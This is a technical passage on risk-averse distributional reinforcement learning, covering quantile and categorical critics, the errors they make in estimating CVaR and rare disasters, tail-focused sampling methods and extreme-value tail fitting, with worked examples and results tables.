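A bootstrapping critic works backwards from the last gamble, for which it stores 20 ten times. One step earlier, its target is 40 with probability 0.96 and -60 with probability 0.04. The disaster again lies below the lowest level, so the critic stores 40 ten times. By the first gamble, it predicts a return of 200 with certainty. The true CVaR at 10% is about 35, which is less than the 150 that ten safe actions would return.

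Rowland and colleagues, in their 2024 analysis of quantile learning, bound the error that remains after convergence under a fixed policy. If $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns that the rewards allow, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution and the true one is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2N(1-\gamma)}$$

A single projection adds an error of at most $(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/2N$, and repeating the projection at every update multiplies this bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between -1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $N = 200$ points, returns range from -100 to 100 and the bound on the total error is 50.

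That guarantee is loose, and looser still for the tail. The 1-Wasserstein distance averages the error over all quantile levels, but in the worst case all of the error lies in the bottom fraction $\alpha$, so the bound on the CVaR is $1/\alpha$ times as large. Rowland and colleagues also note that the largest error at any one level generally does not shrink as the number of points grows, which is why they measure the average. Evenly spaced levels give the smallest bound on that average, but they are not necessarily the best choice for an agent that uses only the lowest tenth of the distribution.

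The bound is tighter when there is little randomness. If everything after the first $k$ steps is certain, it is multiplied by $1-\gamma^k$, which is about a tenth for 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. Categorical critics gain nothing comparable, because their projection keeps spreading probability even when all transitions and rewards are certain. Rowland and colleagues therefore suggest quantile critics for mostly deterministic environments. However, in the robot manipulation comparison by Groom and colleagues, described earlier, the categorical critic C51 was the most accurate even though the dynamics were deterministic. The theorem does not apply directly to that test, because the policy chose its actions partly at random and the critics were neural networks.

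Bootstrapping can also invent an extreme outcome. Rowland and colleagues show this with two states and a single action. Each step pays 2 in the first state and -1 in the second, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A run that never left the first state would return $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, but every run leaves it sooner or later, so the true return is always lower. They worked out what a critic converges to with 2, 5, 20 and 100 points. (The main text has 10 in place of 20.)

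With 2 points, the critic puts half of the probability on a return of 20. The target for the higher of the first state's two points is computed from that point's own value, so the value solves $\theta = 2 + 0.9\,\theta$, which gives 20. The other points' targets depend on this one, directly or indirectly, so they are too high as well. With 100 points, the learned distribution is very close to the true one, although one point is still at 20.

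Adding points does not stop the top point from copying itself if the chance $q$ of staying in the first state is greater than one half. With $N$ points, the top point's own shifted value makes up $q/N$ of the target's probability, which is more than the $1/(2N)$ that lies above the quantile the top point estimates. More points only reduce the probability that the top point carries.

This error is in the upper tail, so it would not affect an agent that uses CVaR. Reversing the signs of the rewards moves it to the lower tail, and the critic then predicts a return of -20 that never happens. In the ten gambles, by contrast, bootstrapping erased a bad outcome that happens a third of the time. The direction of the error depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer can't correct for it by making every agent more or less cautious.

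### Slower convergence under heavy tails

Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, study how closely the average of the $N$ stored points matches the true mean return. If rewards are bounded, the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. If the rewards' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the bound shrinks slightly more slowly, as $\sqrt{\log N}/N$. If rewards are only assumed to have a finite mean, they prove that the error tends to zero as $N$ grows but give no rate, and they warn that heavier tails may slow convergence.

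The effect on CVaR appears even in a single distribution with no bootstrapping. Suppose a return is always -1 or lower and falls below $-x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so that a loss of more than 10 has a probability of 1%. Its true CVaR at 10% is -6.32.

| Points | CVaR at 10% | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | -4.47 | 1.85 |
| 100 | -5.72 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | -6.13 | 0.19 |

Using ten times as many points reduces the error only by a factor of about three. All the estimates are too optimistic, which is typical of smooth distributions. Each point represents a slice of probability and sits at the middle quantile of that slice. In a lower tail that thins out, the slice extends further below this quantile than above it, so the slice's average is worse than the stored value. The lowest slice has the largest error because it contains the most extreme losses.

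Rowland and colleagues found a small environment in which critics with few points estimated the mean poorly at every learning rate, while critics with more points had roughly the same error as ordinary value learning. On their main set of nine environments, 16 points did about as well as 128, and they report that tens of points are generally enough in practice. But this advice is for estimating a mean. The lowest of 16 levels is 3.1%, so a critic with 16 points would store nothing about a disaster with a probability of 3%.

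In tests with rewards so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, quantile learning with 128 points estimated the mean much more accurately than ordinary value learning did. An extreme reward moves each quantile estimate by no more than a mild one does, so a few extreme rewards cannot distort the average. This both helps and hurts a cautious agent, because the size of the worst losses is part of what CVaR should reflect.

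### Quantiles out of order and smoothed losses

The examples so far assume that training brings every point to its correct value. A neural network that outputs many quantiles may put them in the wrong order. Suppose a critic with 10 points outputs 3 for the 5% level, -4 for the 15% level and higher values for the rest. An agent that takes the CVaR at 10% from the output labelled 5% gets 3, but it gets -4 if it sorts the outputs first.

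Sorting never increases the average error of the quantile curve, and it takes almost no computation. Sorting is less useful for IQN, which computes CVaR from random levels between 0 and $\alpha$. If the network puts one of its lowest returns at a level above $\alpha$, the calculation leaves it out.

The more thorough repair is to build the order of the quantiles into the network, and Rowland and colleagues cite several designs from 2020 and 2021 that do so. A network can output the lowest quantile and a series of gaps that are never negative, then add up the gaps to get the other quantiles. It can also output the parameters of a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that never falls as the level rises. Both designs guarantee a valid quantile curve, but its values can still be inaccurate. A spline also assigns values to levels below the lowest one in training, where its shape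 depends on the designer's choice of curve.

The quantile Huber loss causes a different distortion. When the error between a target and an estimate is smaller than the loss's threshold, the target's effect on the estimate grows with the distance between them, unlike with the pinball loss. If every error is below the threshold, the estimate settles at an expectile, a relative of the quantile that depends on how far outcomes lie from it as well as how many lie on each side.

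How far smoothing moves the tail depends on the units of reward. With a threshold of 1 and returns of 20 and -80, no estimate shifts by more than 1. If the designer divides all rewards by 100, the returns become 0.2 and -0.8, and every error is below the threshold. Converted back to the original units, the lowest of 10 points, which is also the estimated CVaR at 10%, is then -24 instead of 20. This is much closer to the true CVaR of -20, because the loss now responds to the size of the disaster. With 100 points, however, the unsmoothed loss gives a CVaR of exactly -20 and the smoothed loss gives about -30.

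Smoothing makes the tail of a bell-shaped distribution look milder. The 5% quantile of a standard normal distribution is -1.64, but its 5% expectile is -1.14.

Dabney and colleagues set the threshold to 1 and judged the result by game scores, without measuring the shift in the extreme quantiles. The unsmoothed version of QR-DQN reached a mean score of 881% and a median of 199%, compared with 915% and 211% for the smoothed one. Judging by these scores, a designer who needs accurate tail estimates could set the threshold to zero, or make it small relative to the spread of returns, without losing much performance. Networks that keep their quantiles in order do not prevent the shift, since shifted quantiles can still be in order.

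### Tail errors and the policies that result

Researchers rarely report a critic's tail error together with the policy it led to. Groom and colleagues did so with machine replacement, a small standard problem about when to replace a machine that is wearing out. The agent's objective was CVaR at 10%. The best policy has a CVaR of -18.50, compared with -20.08 for the policy with the highest mean return. The data contained many transitions for each state and action, so the critics could train on the full mixture of next states. Each critic had six training runs.

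Groom and colleagues define the tail error as the average absolute gap between the learned and true quantiles over all levels up to 10%, measured in the state where the agent makes the decision.

| Critic | Runs that found the best policy | Mean CVaR of the learned policy | Tail error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 6 of 6 | -18.50 | 1.3 |
| IQN | 6 of 6 | -18.50 | 5.3 |
| FlowIQN | 5 of 6 | -18.55 | 7.8 to 8.3 |
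| Value Flows | 5 of 6 | -18.61 | 8.6 |
| Uncoupled flow | 0 of 6 | -20.08 | 48.1 to 49.4 |

The uncoupled flow is FlowIQN without the sorting step that pairs low starting numbers with low returns. All six of its runs ended with the risk-neutral policy. The ranges in the table cover 2 to 32 integration steps, and the learned policies were the same at every setting. FlowIQN missed in only one run, and narrowly, since the averages imply that this run found a policy with a CVaR of about -18.8.

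The uncoupled flow fails because it does not keep low returns apart from high ones. Groom and colleagues explain that without sorting, the quantile level given to the network is no longer tied to a quantile of the return, so averaging the network's outputs for low levels does not give the CVaR. The training rule suggests an even simpler failure, in which a perfectly trained network would output the mean return at every level. The network can infer the starting number from the level, but when the pairing is random, the starting number carries no information about the return, so the best first step is towards the mean. From then on, the starting number and the current position together determine a straight line that ends at the mean. An agent using such a network would therefore be risk-neutral at any $\alpha$.

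If this is right, the comparison shows that sorting is essential for a flow critic that takes the quantile level as an input, but not for flow critics in general. Value Flows, which does not sort its samples, still found the best policy in five of six runs.

In a simpler test, Groom and colleagues trained the critics directly on samples from known distributions, without bootstrapping. For a return with two equally likely peaks at -3 and 3, the uncoupled flow had a 2-Wasserstein error of 1.50 to 1.87, and FlowIQN had an error of 0.65 to 0.73. IQN and C51 were more accurate, with errors of 0.17 and 0.23. The uncoupled flow placed probability between the peaks, where there should be almost none.

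They then tested how such errors affect a choice. In each of 32 states, the agent chose between a risky action whose returns had two peaks and a safe action with a higher mean. The agent was risk-seeking and ranked actions by their 90% quantile, so the risky action was the right choice in every state. With FlowIQN, IQN or C51, the agent always chose it. With the uncoupled flow, the agent chose it in 12% of states when using 2 integration steps and in 57% when using 32 steps.

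In a companion test where the two actions had equal means, the uncoupled flow ranked them correctly in at least 99% of states at every number of steps. Its estimates were no better there, but errors affect the decision only when they reverse the order of the actions, and the predicted spread was still wider for the risky action.

The machine replacement results fit this. The best policy's CVaR is only 1.58 higher than the risk-neutral one's, yet IQN found the best policy in every run with a tail error of 5.3. The CVaR gap and the tail error are not directly comparable, because the CVaRs are measured from the start of the episode and the tail error at the state where the agent decides, where the actions may differ by more. Errors that shift both actions' estimates in the same direction also cancel when the agent compares them. But none of the critics had a tail error between 8.6 and 48.1,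 so the results do not show how large the error must be before the agent chooses wrongly. Six runs are also too few to distinguish a success rate of five in six from six in six.

The safe action is worth 15 and the risky one has a CVaR of -20, so an agent that knows the safe action's value chooses correctly as long as it overestimates the risky action's CVaR by less than 35. The categorical critic with the short range overestimates it by 28, so its agent chooses the safe action, while the critic with 10 quantiles overestimates it by 40, which leads its agent to choose the risky one. If the safe action were worth only 5, the margin would be 25 and both agents would choose the risky action.

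## Too few samples of rare outcomes

Even a critic that could store any distribution exactly would have to learn it from experience, and in $n$ tries only about $\alpha n$ outcomes fall in the worst fraction $\alpha$. If an agent tries the risky action from the first section 50 times, it has a 13% chance ($0.96^{50}$) of never seeing the disaster, in which case it takes the gamble whatever its $\alpha$. With 100 tries, the chance of never seeing it falls to 1.7%.

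Having more actions makes this worse. Suppose an agent has ten separate actions with these same odds and has tried each of them 50 times. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the ten has not produced a disaster, and the agent will prefer that one.

### Why the tail comes last

Statisticians have a standard approximation for the variance of a quantile estimated from many independent tries. If $f$ is the probability density of the return and $q_u$ the true quantile at level $u$, then

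$$\text{Var}(\hat q_u) \approx \frac{u(1-u)}{n\,f(q_u)^2}$$

The numerator shrinks towards the tail, but in a thinning tail the squared density shrinks faster. The matching formula for CVaR uses the shortfall below the VaR, $b$:

$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha) \approx \frac{\text{Var}\big[(b-Z)^+\big]}{\alpha^2\, n}$$

For returns with a standard normal distribution, the table shows how many tries bring the standard error down to 0.05. The mean needs 400.

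| Level | Tries for the quantile | Tries for the CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 630 | 550 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 5,600 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 58,000 |

The risky action's CVaR is even harder to estimate. After 100 tries, the action's estimated mean has a standard error of about 2, but its estimated CVaR at 10% has a standard error of about 20, as large as the CVaR itself. Reducing the CVaR's standard error to 2 takes about 9,600 tries.

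On average, small samples also make CVaR look better than it is. CVaR is a maximum over thresholds $b$, and noise in the data tends to raise a maximum. With ten tries, the estimated CVaR at 10% is the worst outcome seen. For the risky action, that estimate is 20 about two times out of three and -80 otherwise, so it averages -13.5, while the true CVaR is -20.

An agent that learns in small steps faces a further delay. Suppose two quantile estimates for the risky action both start at 0, where 4% of targets lie below them, and the agent updates them using the pinball loss with a step size of 1. On average, the median estimate rises by $0.5 - 0.04 = 0.46$ per update and reaches 20 after about 44 updates. The 1% quantile estimate has four times as far to go, to -80, and falls by only 0.03 per update, so it takes about 2,700 updates. A designer who stops training when the average return levels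 off may stop long before the lower tail has settled.

### More quantiles and more data

Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, bound the sampling error of a bootstrapping quantile critic. For $m$ points and $n$ samples of each state-action pair, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no stored quantile in any of the $S$ states is off by more than

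$$C\sqrt{\frac{m\,\log(6Sm/\delta)}{n}}$$

This is the distance from the quantiles that the same critic would learn from unlimited data, and the projection error from the previous section adds to it. The proof assumes a fixed policy, finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that supplies the same number of independent samples for every state and action, however rarely the policy visits them. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a continuous density, which either stays above a positive minimum or falls to zero in a regular way at both ends. The constant $C$ depends on the environment and policy and can grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

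The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it would for an ordinary average, but grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The variance formula suggests that the bound grows with $m$ because adding points moves the lowest level further into the tail, where there are fewer samples. In an exponential tail, the density at level $u$ is proportional to $u$, so the quantile's standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{un}$. The lowest of $m$ levels is $1/(2m)$, so the error there is proportional to $\sqrt{2m/n}$.

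This conflicts with the need for fine resolution. Cheng and colleagues also bound the error that remains with unlimited data by $\omega(1/2m)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\omega(h)$ is the largest change in the true quantile curve over a step of length $h$. If the curve had a bounded slope, the two bounds together would be smallest when $m$ grew roughly as the cube root of $n$, so a thousand times as much data would justify only ten times as many points.

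In practice, extra points may add little error. In simulations with two states and between 10 and 10,000 samples, the error of the worst quantile fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and hardly depended on $m$. The bound allows the error with 100 points to be more than twice the error with 20, but the fitted curves differ by less than 5%. This was an easy test, because the rewards were smooth and had no rare disasters. Still, the bound concerns the single worst quantile, whereas CVaR averages the lowest $\alpha m$ points, and its sampling error depends mainly on $\alpha n$. For a CVaR agent, the shortage of bad outcomes is likely to matter more than the number of points.

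The theorem does not cover the risky action, because a reward that is either 20 or -80 has no density. For this action, the choice of $m$ can matter a great deal. A critic with 13 points has its lowest level at 3.8%, just under the true 4% chance of disaster. In about 40% of data sets with 1,000 tries, disasters make up less than 3.8% of the outcomes. A critic fitted perfectly to such a data set stores 20 at every point, so its CVaR at 10% is 20. When the critic is fitted to one of the other data sets, its CVaR is usually -56.9.

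### Heavy-tailed rewards

The variance formula for CVaR fails when the worst losses are so large that their variance is infinite. In the heavy-tailed example of the previous section, the return falls below $-x$ with probability $1/x^2$ and the true CVaR at 10% is -6.32. A tenth of that figure comes from losses that occur less than once in 1,000 tries, so a typical data set of 1,000 tries contains few or none of them. But one such data set in a hundred contains a loss of more than 316, which by itself shifts the estimate by about 3, half the true CVaR. The estimate improves slowly with more data, and a single extreme loss can undo the apparent progress.

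*Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* (2020) examines how such outliers affect an agent's policy. The paper is motivated by finance, where daily returns on the S&P 500 index have a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 10 or more, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the best action is different in each state. Outliers shift the agent's value estimates enough to reverse its preferences, even late in training. If the designer lowers the learning rate quickly, the agent may settle on the wrong action, but if the designer waits for the policy to stop changing, the rate may never fall.

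In this study, storing a distribution does not help by itself, because the agent averages all the returns it has stored and gives every outlier full weight. The remedy is to estimate the mean by maximum likelihood under a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution and so gives extreme observations less weight. The update also treats the immediate reward separately from the estimated value of the next state, because outliers still affect the reward after the value has stabilized. The resulting agent learned much faster and kept to its policy, including when the rewards came from actual S&P 500 returns.

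But that agent is risk-neutral, and an agent that maximises CVaR cannot discount extreme losses in this way. It could estimate the tail from the fitted t distribution, but its caution would then depend on the assumed shape. Extreme value methods have the same problem.

### How caution limits the data

The bound of Cheng and colleagues assumes equal data for every action, but a learning agent collects data mainly on the actions it prefers, which makes some errors permanent. The agent in the first section wrongly turns down the risky action because it estimates the chance of disaster at 2% when it is really 0.1%. Bad luck alone can produce that estimate, since there is a 5% chance that the first 50 tries include a disaster, and one in 50 is 2%. It would take another 150 tries without a disaster to bring the estimate down to the break-even point of 0.5%, but the agent never makes them because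 it now avoids the risky action. An agent that underestimates the danger keeps taking the risky action, and the disasters it suffers eventually correct its estimate.

Keramati and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2020). The agent still aims for a high CVaR, but while exploring, it makes its estimates optimistic by moving probability from the lower tail of each return distribution to the upper tail. It moves less probability as it gains experience with an action. They reported that this method found policies with the best CVaR faster than existing methods in several simulated environments.

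As a simplified example, suppose that after $k$ tries the agent subtracts $0.2/\sqrt{k}$ from its estimated probability of disaster. With one disaster in 50 tries, it subtracts 0.028 from 0.02, treats the action as free of disasters and tries it again. If the true chance of disaster is 4%, the subtraction typically keeps the agent trying the action for about 33 tries, with 1.3 disasters expected in that time. These disasters do little harm in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real robot, which is why methods such as COX-Q restrain their optimism near a cost limit.

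### Learning from the worst episodes

Some agents learn by policy gradient: they run a batch of episodes and adjust the policy directly, making the actions of better episodes more likely. To maximise CVaR, such an agent uses only the worst episodes in the batch. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the usual estimate of the gradient for $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ as

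$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q_\alpha} (R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\hat q_\alpha$ the $\alpha$-quantile of the batch. Each bad episode makes its own actions less likely, in proportion to how far it fell below the quantile.

With 20 episodes and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the agent discards the 18 with the highest returns. The second-worst return gets zero weight because it is the quantile itself, so a single episode determines the update. Successful episodes never contribute. If the worst returns are all equal, the gradient is zero. Suppose a policy takes the risky action in all 20 episodes. The agent then learns only from a batch with exactly one disaster, which has a probability of 37%.

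A designer can get more information from each batch by making bad conditions more common in training, as Greenberg and colleagues do with an adaptive sampling scheme. In the example, the designer could raise the rate of disasters from 4% to 40% and count each disaster as a tenth of one. The estimated probability stays correct on average, and its variance falls by a factor of 16, so 100 tries become as informative as 1,600. Luo and Delage left this method out of their comparison because it requires control over the environment's randomness.

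Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no such control. It limits every episode's return to a cap $c$ and then maximises the ordinary mean, so the agent learns from all episodes. At each step the agent receives $\min(k_t, c) - \min(k_{t-1}, c)$, where $k_t$ is the reward collected so far, much as Muni and colleagues spread the shortfall over an episode. The right cap is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR. In the choice between the safe and the risky action, that policy always returns 15. With a cap of 15, the risky action has a mean of only 11.2, so the agent chooses the safe one. But the designer rarely knows the right cap in advance, and a cap of 19 would be enough to make the agent choose the risky action.

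Luo and Delage instead use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-w)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\text{VaR}_u(Z)\big]$$

with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$. Both terms have the same value, so the objective is still CVaR, but the agent can learn the second term from every step of every episode. It works as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a level $u$ and looks up the critic's quantile at that level, which becomes the target return.
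2. After each reward it subtracts the reward from the target and divides by $\gamma$, then finds the level at which the next state's quantile curve reaches the new target.
3. An action scores well if it leaves the agent short of the target less often than the current level implies.
4. The agent combines this gradient with the ordinary CVaR gradient. The weight $w$ can shrink to zero as training proceeds.

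The tests covered a maze, a simulated moon landing and a pendulum balanced on a cart. In each, one region gave a noisy reward that was no higher on average than a noise-free one, so a cautious agent should avoid it. Agents updated their policies after every 20 episodes, and each method had ten runs. In the maze, the ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy because the worst exploratory episodes all had the same return. Return capping reached high returns but did not take the safe route in every run, while the combined method quickly and reliably learned to take it. In the landing task, only the combined method came close to landing on the noise-free side every time. On the pendulum, the ordinary gradient was slow to learn to avoid the noisy region, return capping learned quickly but kept entering it, and the combined method learned quickly and avoided it.

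These gains are in the speed of learning. The noise appeared on every visit to the risky region, so a few visits were enough to reveal it. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 tries would still be just as scarce in the data, even if the agent used the data from every step. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

### Choosing what to simulate

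An agent can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare bad episode without seeing a complete one. In the two-gamble example, both gambles lose in 1% of episodes. If an agent estimates that probability by counting such episodes, 100 episodes give a standard error about as large as the probability itself. But those episodes contain 200 gambles, of which about 20 lose. If the gambles are independent and have the same odds, the agent can square the estimated chance of one loss to get the probability of two, which reduces the standard error to about 42% of that probability. A bootstrapping critic combines experience from different episodes in a similar way.

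Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, extend this to estimating the CVaR of a finished policy. Their method, TIS, assumes a simulator that the designer can query with any state and action to get a reward and a next state. The designer has a fixed number of queries and must decide which state-action pairs to use them on.

Sampling complete episodes uses most of the queries on ordinary outcomes. In an inventory task with eight steps per episode, 49,200 queries produced 6,150 returns, of which 615 fell in the worst tenth. Sampling every state-action pair equally wastes queries on pairs that don't affect the tail. Sampling pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them is better, but a frequently visited pair may have predictable outcomes.

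TIS scores each pair by its influence on the CVaR estimate. For every possible outcome of a query, it calculates how much the estimate would shift if that outcome became slightly more common. The influence scale $\sigma_g$ of a pair $g$ is the standard deviation of these shifts over the pair's possible outcomes. $\sigma_g$ is large if the outcomes vary and the variation changes how far bad episodes fall below the VaR. If a pair can come up at several stages of an episode, TIS adds up an outcome's effects across those stages before taking the standard deviation, because one query improves the estimate at all of them.

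With $n_g$ queries for each pair, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

and this sum is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. With two pairs whose scales are 3 and 1, splitting 400 queries evenly gives an error of 0.05, and splitting them 300 to 100 gives 0.04. The true scales are unknown, so TIS proceeds in stages.

1. It queries every pair equally often in a small pilot and fits a model of the environment to the answers.
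2. It works backwards through the model to find the return distribution, the VaR and the influence scale of each pair.
3. It divides most of the remaining budget in proportion to the scales and spreads a small share evenly.
4. It discards the pilot data and computes the CVaR from the new answers.

Bourigault and colleagues prove that, with enough queries, this method does as well as it would if the scales were known from the start, even counting the queries used in the pilot. The proof holds for a fixed environment, and they note that it gives no uniform guarantee as the important events become rarer.

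A test with ten actions, all equally likely under the policy, shows both the benefit and the weakness of TIS. In one version, every action has the same mean and variance, but only one can return less than the VaR. With 100 queries per action, TIS had 0.22 times the mean squared error of equal sampling. In another version, each action has the same 1% chance of a very low return, so equal sampling is ideal. Here TIS had 5.4 times the error of equal sampling because its pilot often missed the low returns. The pilot's 40 queries for an action had a 67% chance of containing none, and TIS then gave that action too small a share of the budget.

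The safeguard is a defensive mixture, an older idea from statistics. The anchored version of TIS averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair then gets at least half of what either rule alone would give it, so the approximate error is at most twice that of the better rule. Anchoring reduced the 5.4 to 2.0 but raised the 0.22 to 0.37. It offers little protection for a pair that looks both rarely visited and harmless in the pilot.

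Sometimes a tail-specific score has nothing to add. If the best possible return is $x^*$ and anything worse has a total probability below $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

For the risky action, the CVaR is $(16 - 0.9 \times 20)/0.1 = -20$. CVaR then moves exactly with the mean, so the queries that most improve the estimate of the mean also most improve the estimate of the CVaR, and the mean's influence scores are easier to learn than the CVaR's.

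The main navigation test was CliffWalking, a standard grid world in which the agent must walk past a cliff. The ground is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. A fall gives a reward of -100 and returns the agent to the start. The evaluated policy walks along the cliff's edge, and its CVaR at 10% over 20 steps is about -813. The table gives the typical error of each method's estimate in the same units as the CVaR, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

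| How the budget is spent | 50 queries per pair | 400 queries per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 130 | 46.6 |
| Complete episodes | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| By estimated visits | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| By estimated influence on the mean | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| TIS | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| Anchored TIS | 16.9 | 4.7 |

At the larger budget, TIS cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete episodes, but by only 18% compared with the scores for the mean. At the smaller budget, it did no better than those scores. Bourigault and colleagues attribute most of the gain to reusing each answer at every stage where the same state and action can occur. A CVaR of -813 means an average of about eight falls per episode in the worst tenth of episodes, so falls are not rare in this environment.

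The method also applies to language models that review their own answers, since an evaluator can write a prompt containing any answer and confidence level and sample the model's response. In one set of workflows, a model answered a multiple-choice question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and then, depending on its stated confidence, reconsidered, challenged or verified its answer. With six calls per run and 400 queries per pair, plain TIS did worse than equal sampling for two of six models. Anchored TIS had 6% to 9% of the mean squared error of equal sampling, and the lowest error of all methods for five of the six.

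In a second set, models reviewed numerical answers about financial reports from the FinQA dataset. Bourigault and colleagues finalized the anchored design before collecting these data. With 400 or 800 queries per pair, the anchored design's error was 68% to 88% of the error from complete episodes for Phi-4-mini, but complete episodes did better for Qwen3-4B, which rarely made mistakes. Scores for the mean worked at least as well as the tail scores in all 16 FinQA comparisons, as the formula for rare failures suggests. In both sets, the queries drew on stored response distributions instead of live models.

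All of this requires restarting the environment from a chosen point. A simulator allows that, and so does a workflow whose whole state fits in a prompt. A robot near a real cliff or an investor during a market crash can't restart, and has only the episodes that actually happen. TIS also evaluates one fixed policy over a finite set of states, so an agent that is still learning would have to repeat the calculation as its policy changed.

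## Extrapolating to outcomes rarer than the data

An agent that cannot restart its environment can still learn more from its data by assuming something about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast floods and set insurance reserves, supplies such an assumption. It lets the agent use moderately bad outcomes, of which it has many, to estimate much worse ones that it has rarely or never seen. This section follows the literature in measuring losses, so larger numbers are worse.

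### The generalised Pareto tail

Choose a high threshold $u$ and keep only the losses $X$ above it. The amount by which a loss exceeds $u$ is its excess. In the 1970s, Pickands and, separately, Balkema and de Haan proved that for a wide class of distributions the excesses take on a single form as $u$ rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This form is the generalised Pareto distribution:

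$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. The tail is heavy when the shape is positive. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail, and when it is negative, no loss can exceed $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. The theorem covers any distribution for which the largest value in a sample, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as the sample grows. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) states that this includes essentially all common distributions used in applications. In the heavy-tailed example of the last two sections, the excesses follow the theorem's formula exactly, with a shape of 0.5 at every threshold.

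If a fraction $p_u$ of all losses exceed $u$, the probability of a loss above $x$ is $p_u$ times the expression above, with $y = x - u$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $x$ gives the VaR:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi} - 1\Big]$$

The excesses above the VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution too, with the same shape and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR}_\alpha - u)$. The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by $1-\xi$, so

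$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1-\xi}$$

This holds for shapes below 1. From 1 upwards, the mean excess and the CVaR are infinite.

Suppose that 5% of losses exceed a threshold of 10, the scale is 4, and the agent guards against the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

| Shape $\xi$ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| -0.25 | 20 | 21 |
| 0 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 51 |
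| 0.5 | 59 | 115 |
| 0.75 | 105 | 406 |

The CVaR more than doubles when the shape parameter rises from 0.25 to 0.5, yet the two tails look similar in ordinary data. The median excess is 3.0 with the first shape and 3.3 with the second.

The shape is also the hardest parameter to estimate. A shape fitted to $k$ excesses by maximum likelihood has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. With 1,000 tries, about 50 losses exceed the threshold, so if the true shape is 0.25, the standard error is 0.18, which is too large to distinguish 0.25 from 0.5 reliably. Together, the errors in shape and scale give the fitted CVaR a standard error of about 19. This is only slightly more precise than the plain estimate, which at this level is the worst of the 1,000 losses and has a standard deviation of about 22.

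### Where the tail begins

A lower threshold supplies more excesses. If the generalised Pareto form held with the same shape down to a threshold that 20% of losses exceed, there would be 200 excesses, and the standard error of the CVaR would fall from 19 to about 15. But the theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, so the lower the threshold, the less reason to expect the form to hold. Troop and colleagues distinguish two errors that a low threshold causes. The true tail differs from any generalised Pareto distribution, and the agent estimates the scale and shape from data that do not come from one. They derive corrections for both errors, which allow a lower threshold, and point out that the usual estimator has no guarantee unless the fit is exact.

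The choice of threshold matters most for the quantities that a cautious agent needs. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, describe estimates of high quantiles as highly sensitive to the threshold. Their method picks the threshold automatically and carries the uncertainty about it through to the final estimate. None of the reinforcement learning methods below accounts for this uncertainty. They also have to cope with a loss distribution that changes every time the agent improves its policy, a problem that a hydrologist studying a river's past floods does not have.

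### Fitting the tail to complete episodes

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) presents the cleanest application, a policy gradient method called POTPG ("peaks over threshold policy gradient"). It takes the total loss of each episode in a fresh batch as input. These losses are independent, as the statistical theory requires, because the episodes all use the same policy and run separately.

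1. The agent runs a batch of episodes and takes the 79th to the 98th percentiles of their losses as 20 candidate thresholds.
2. It fits a tail above each candidate and tests how well the fit matches the excesses. It aims for the lowest threshold above which every candidate passes the test, and computes the CVaR from the fit there.
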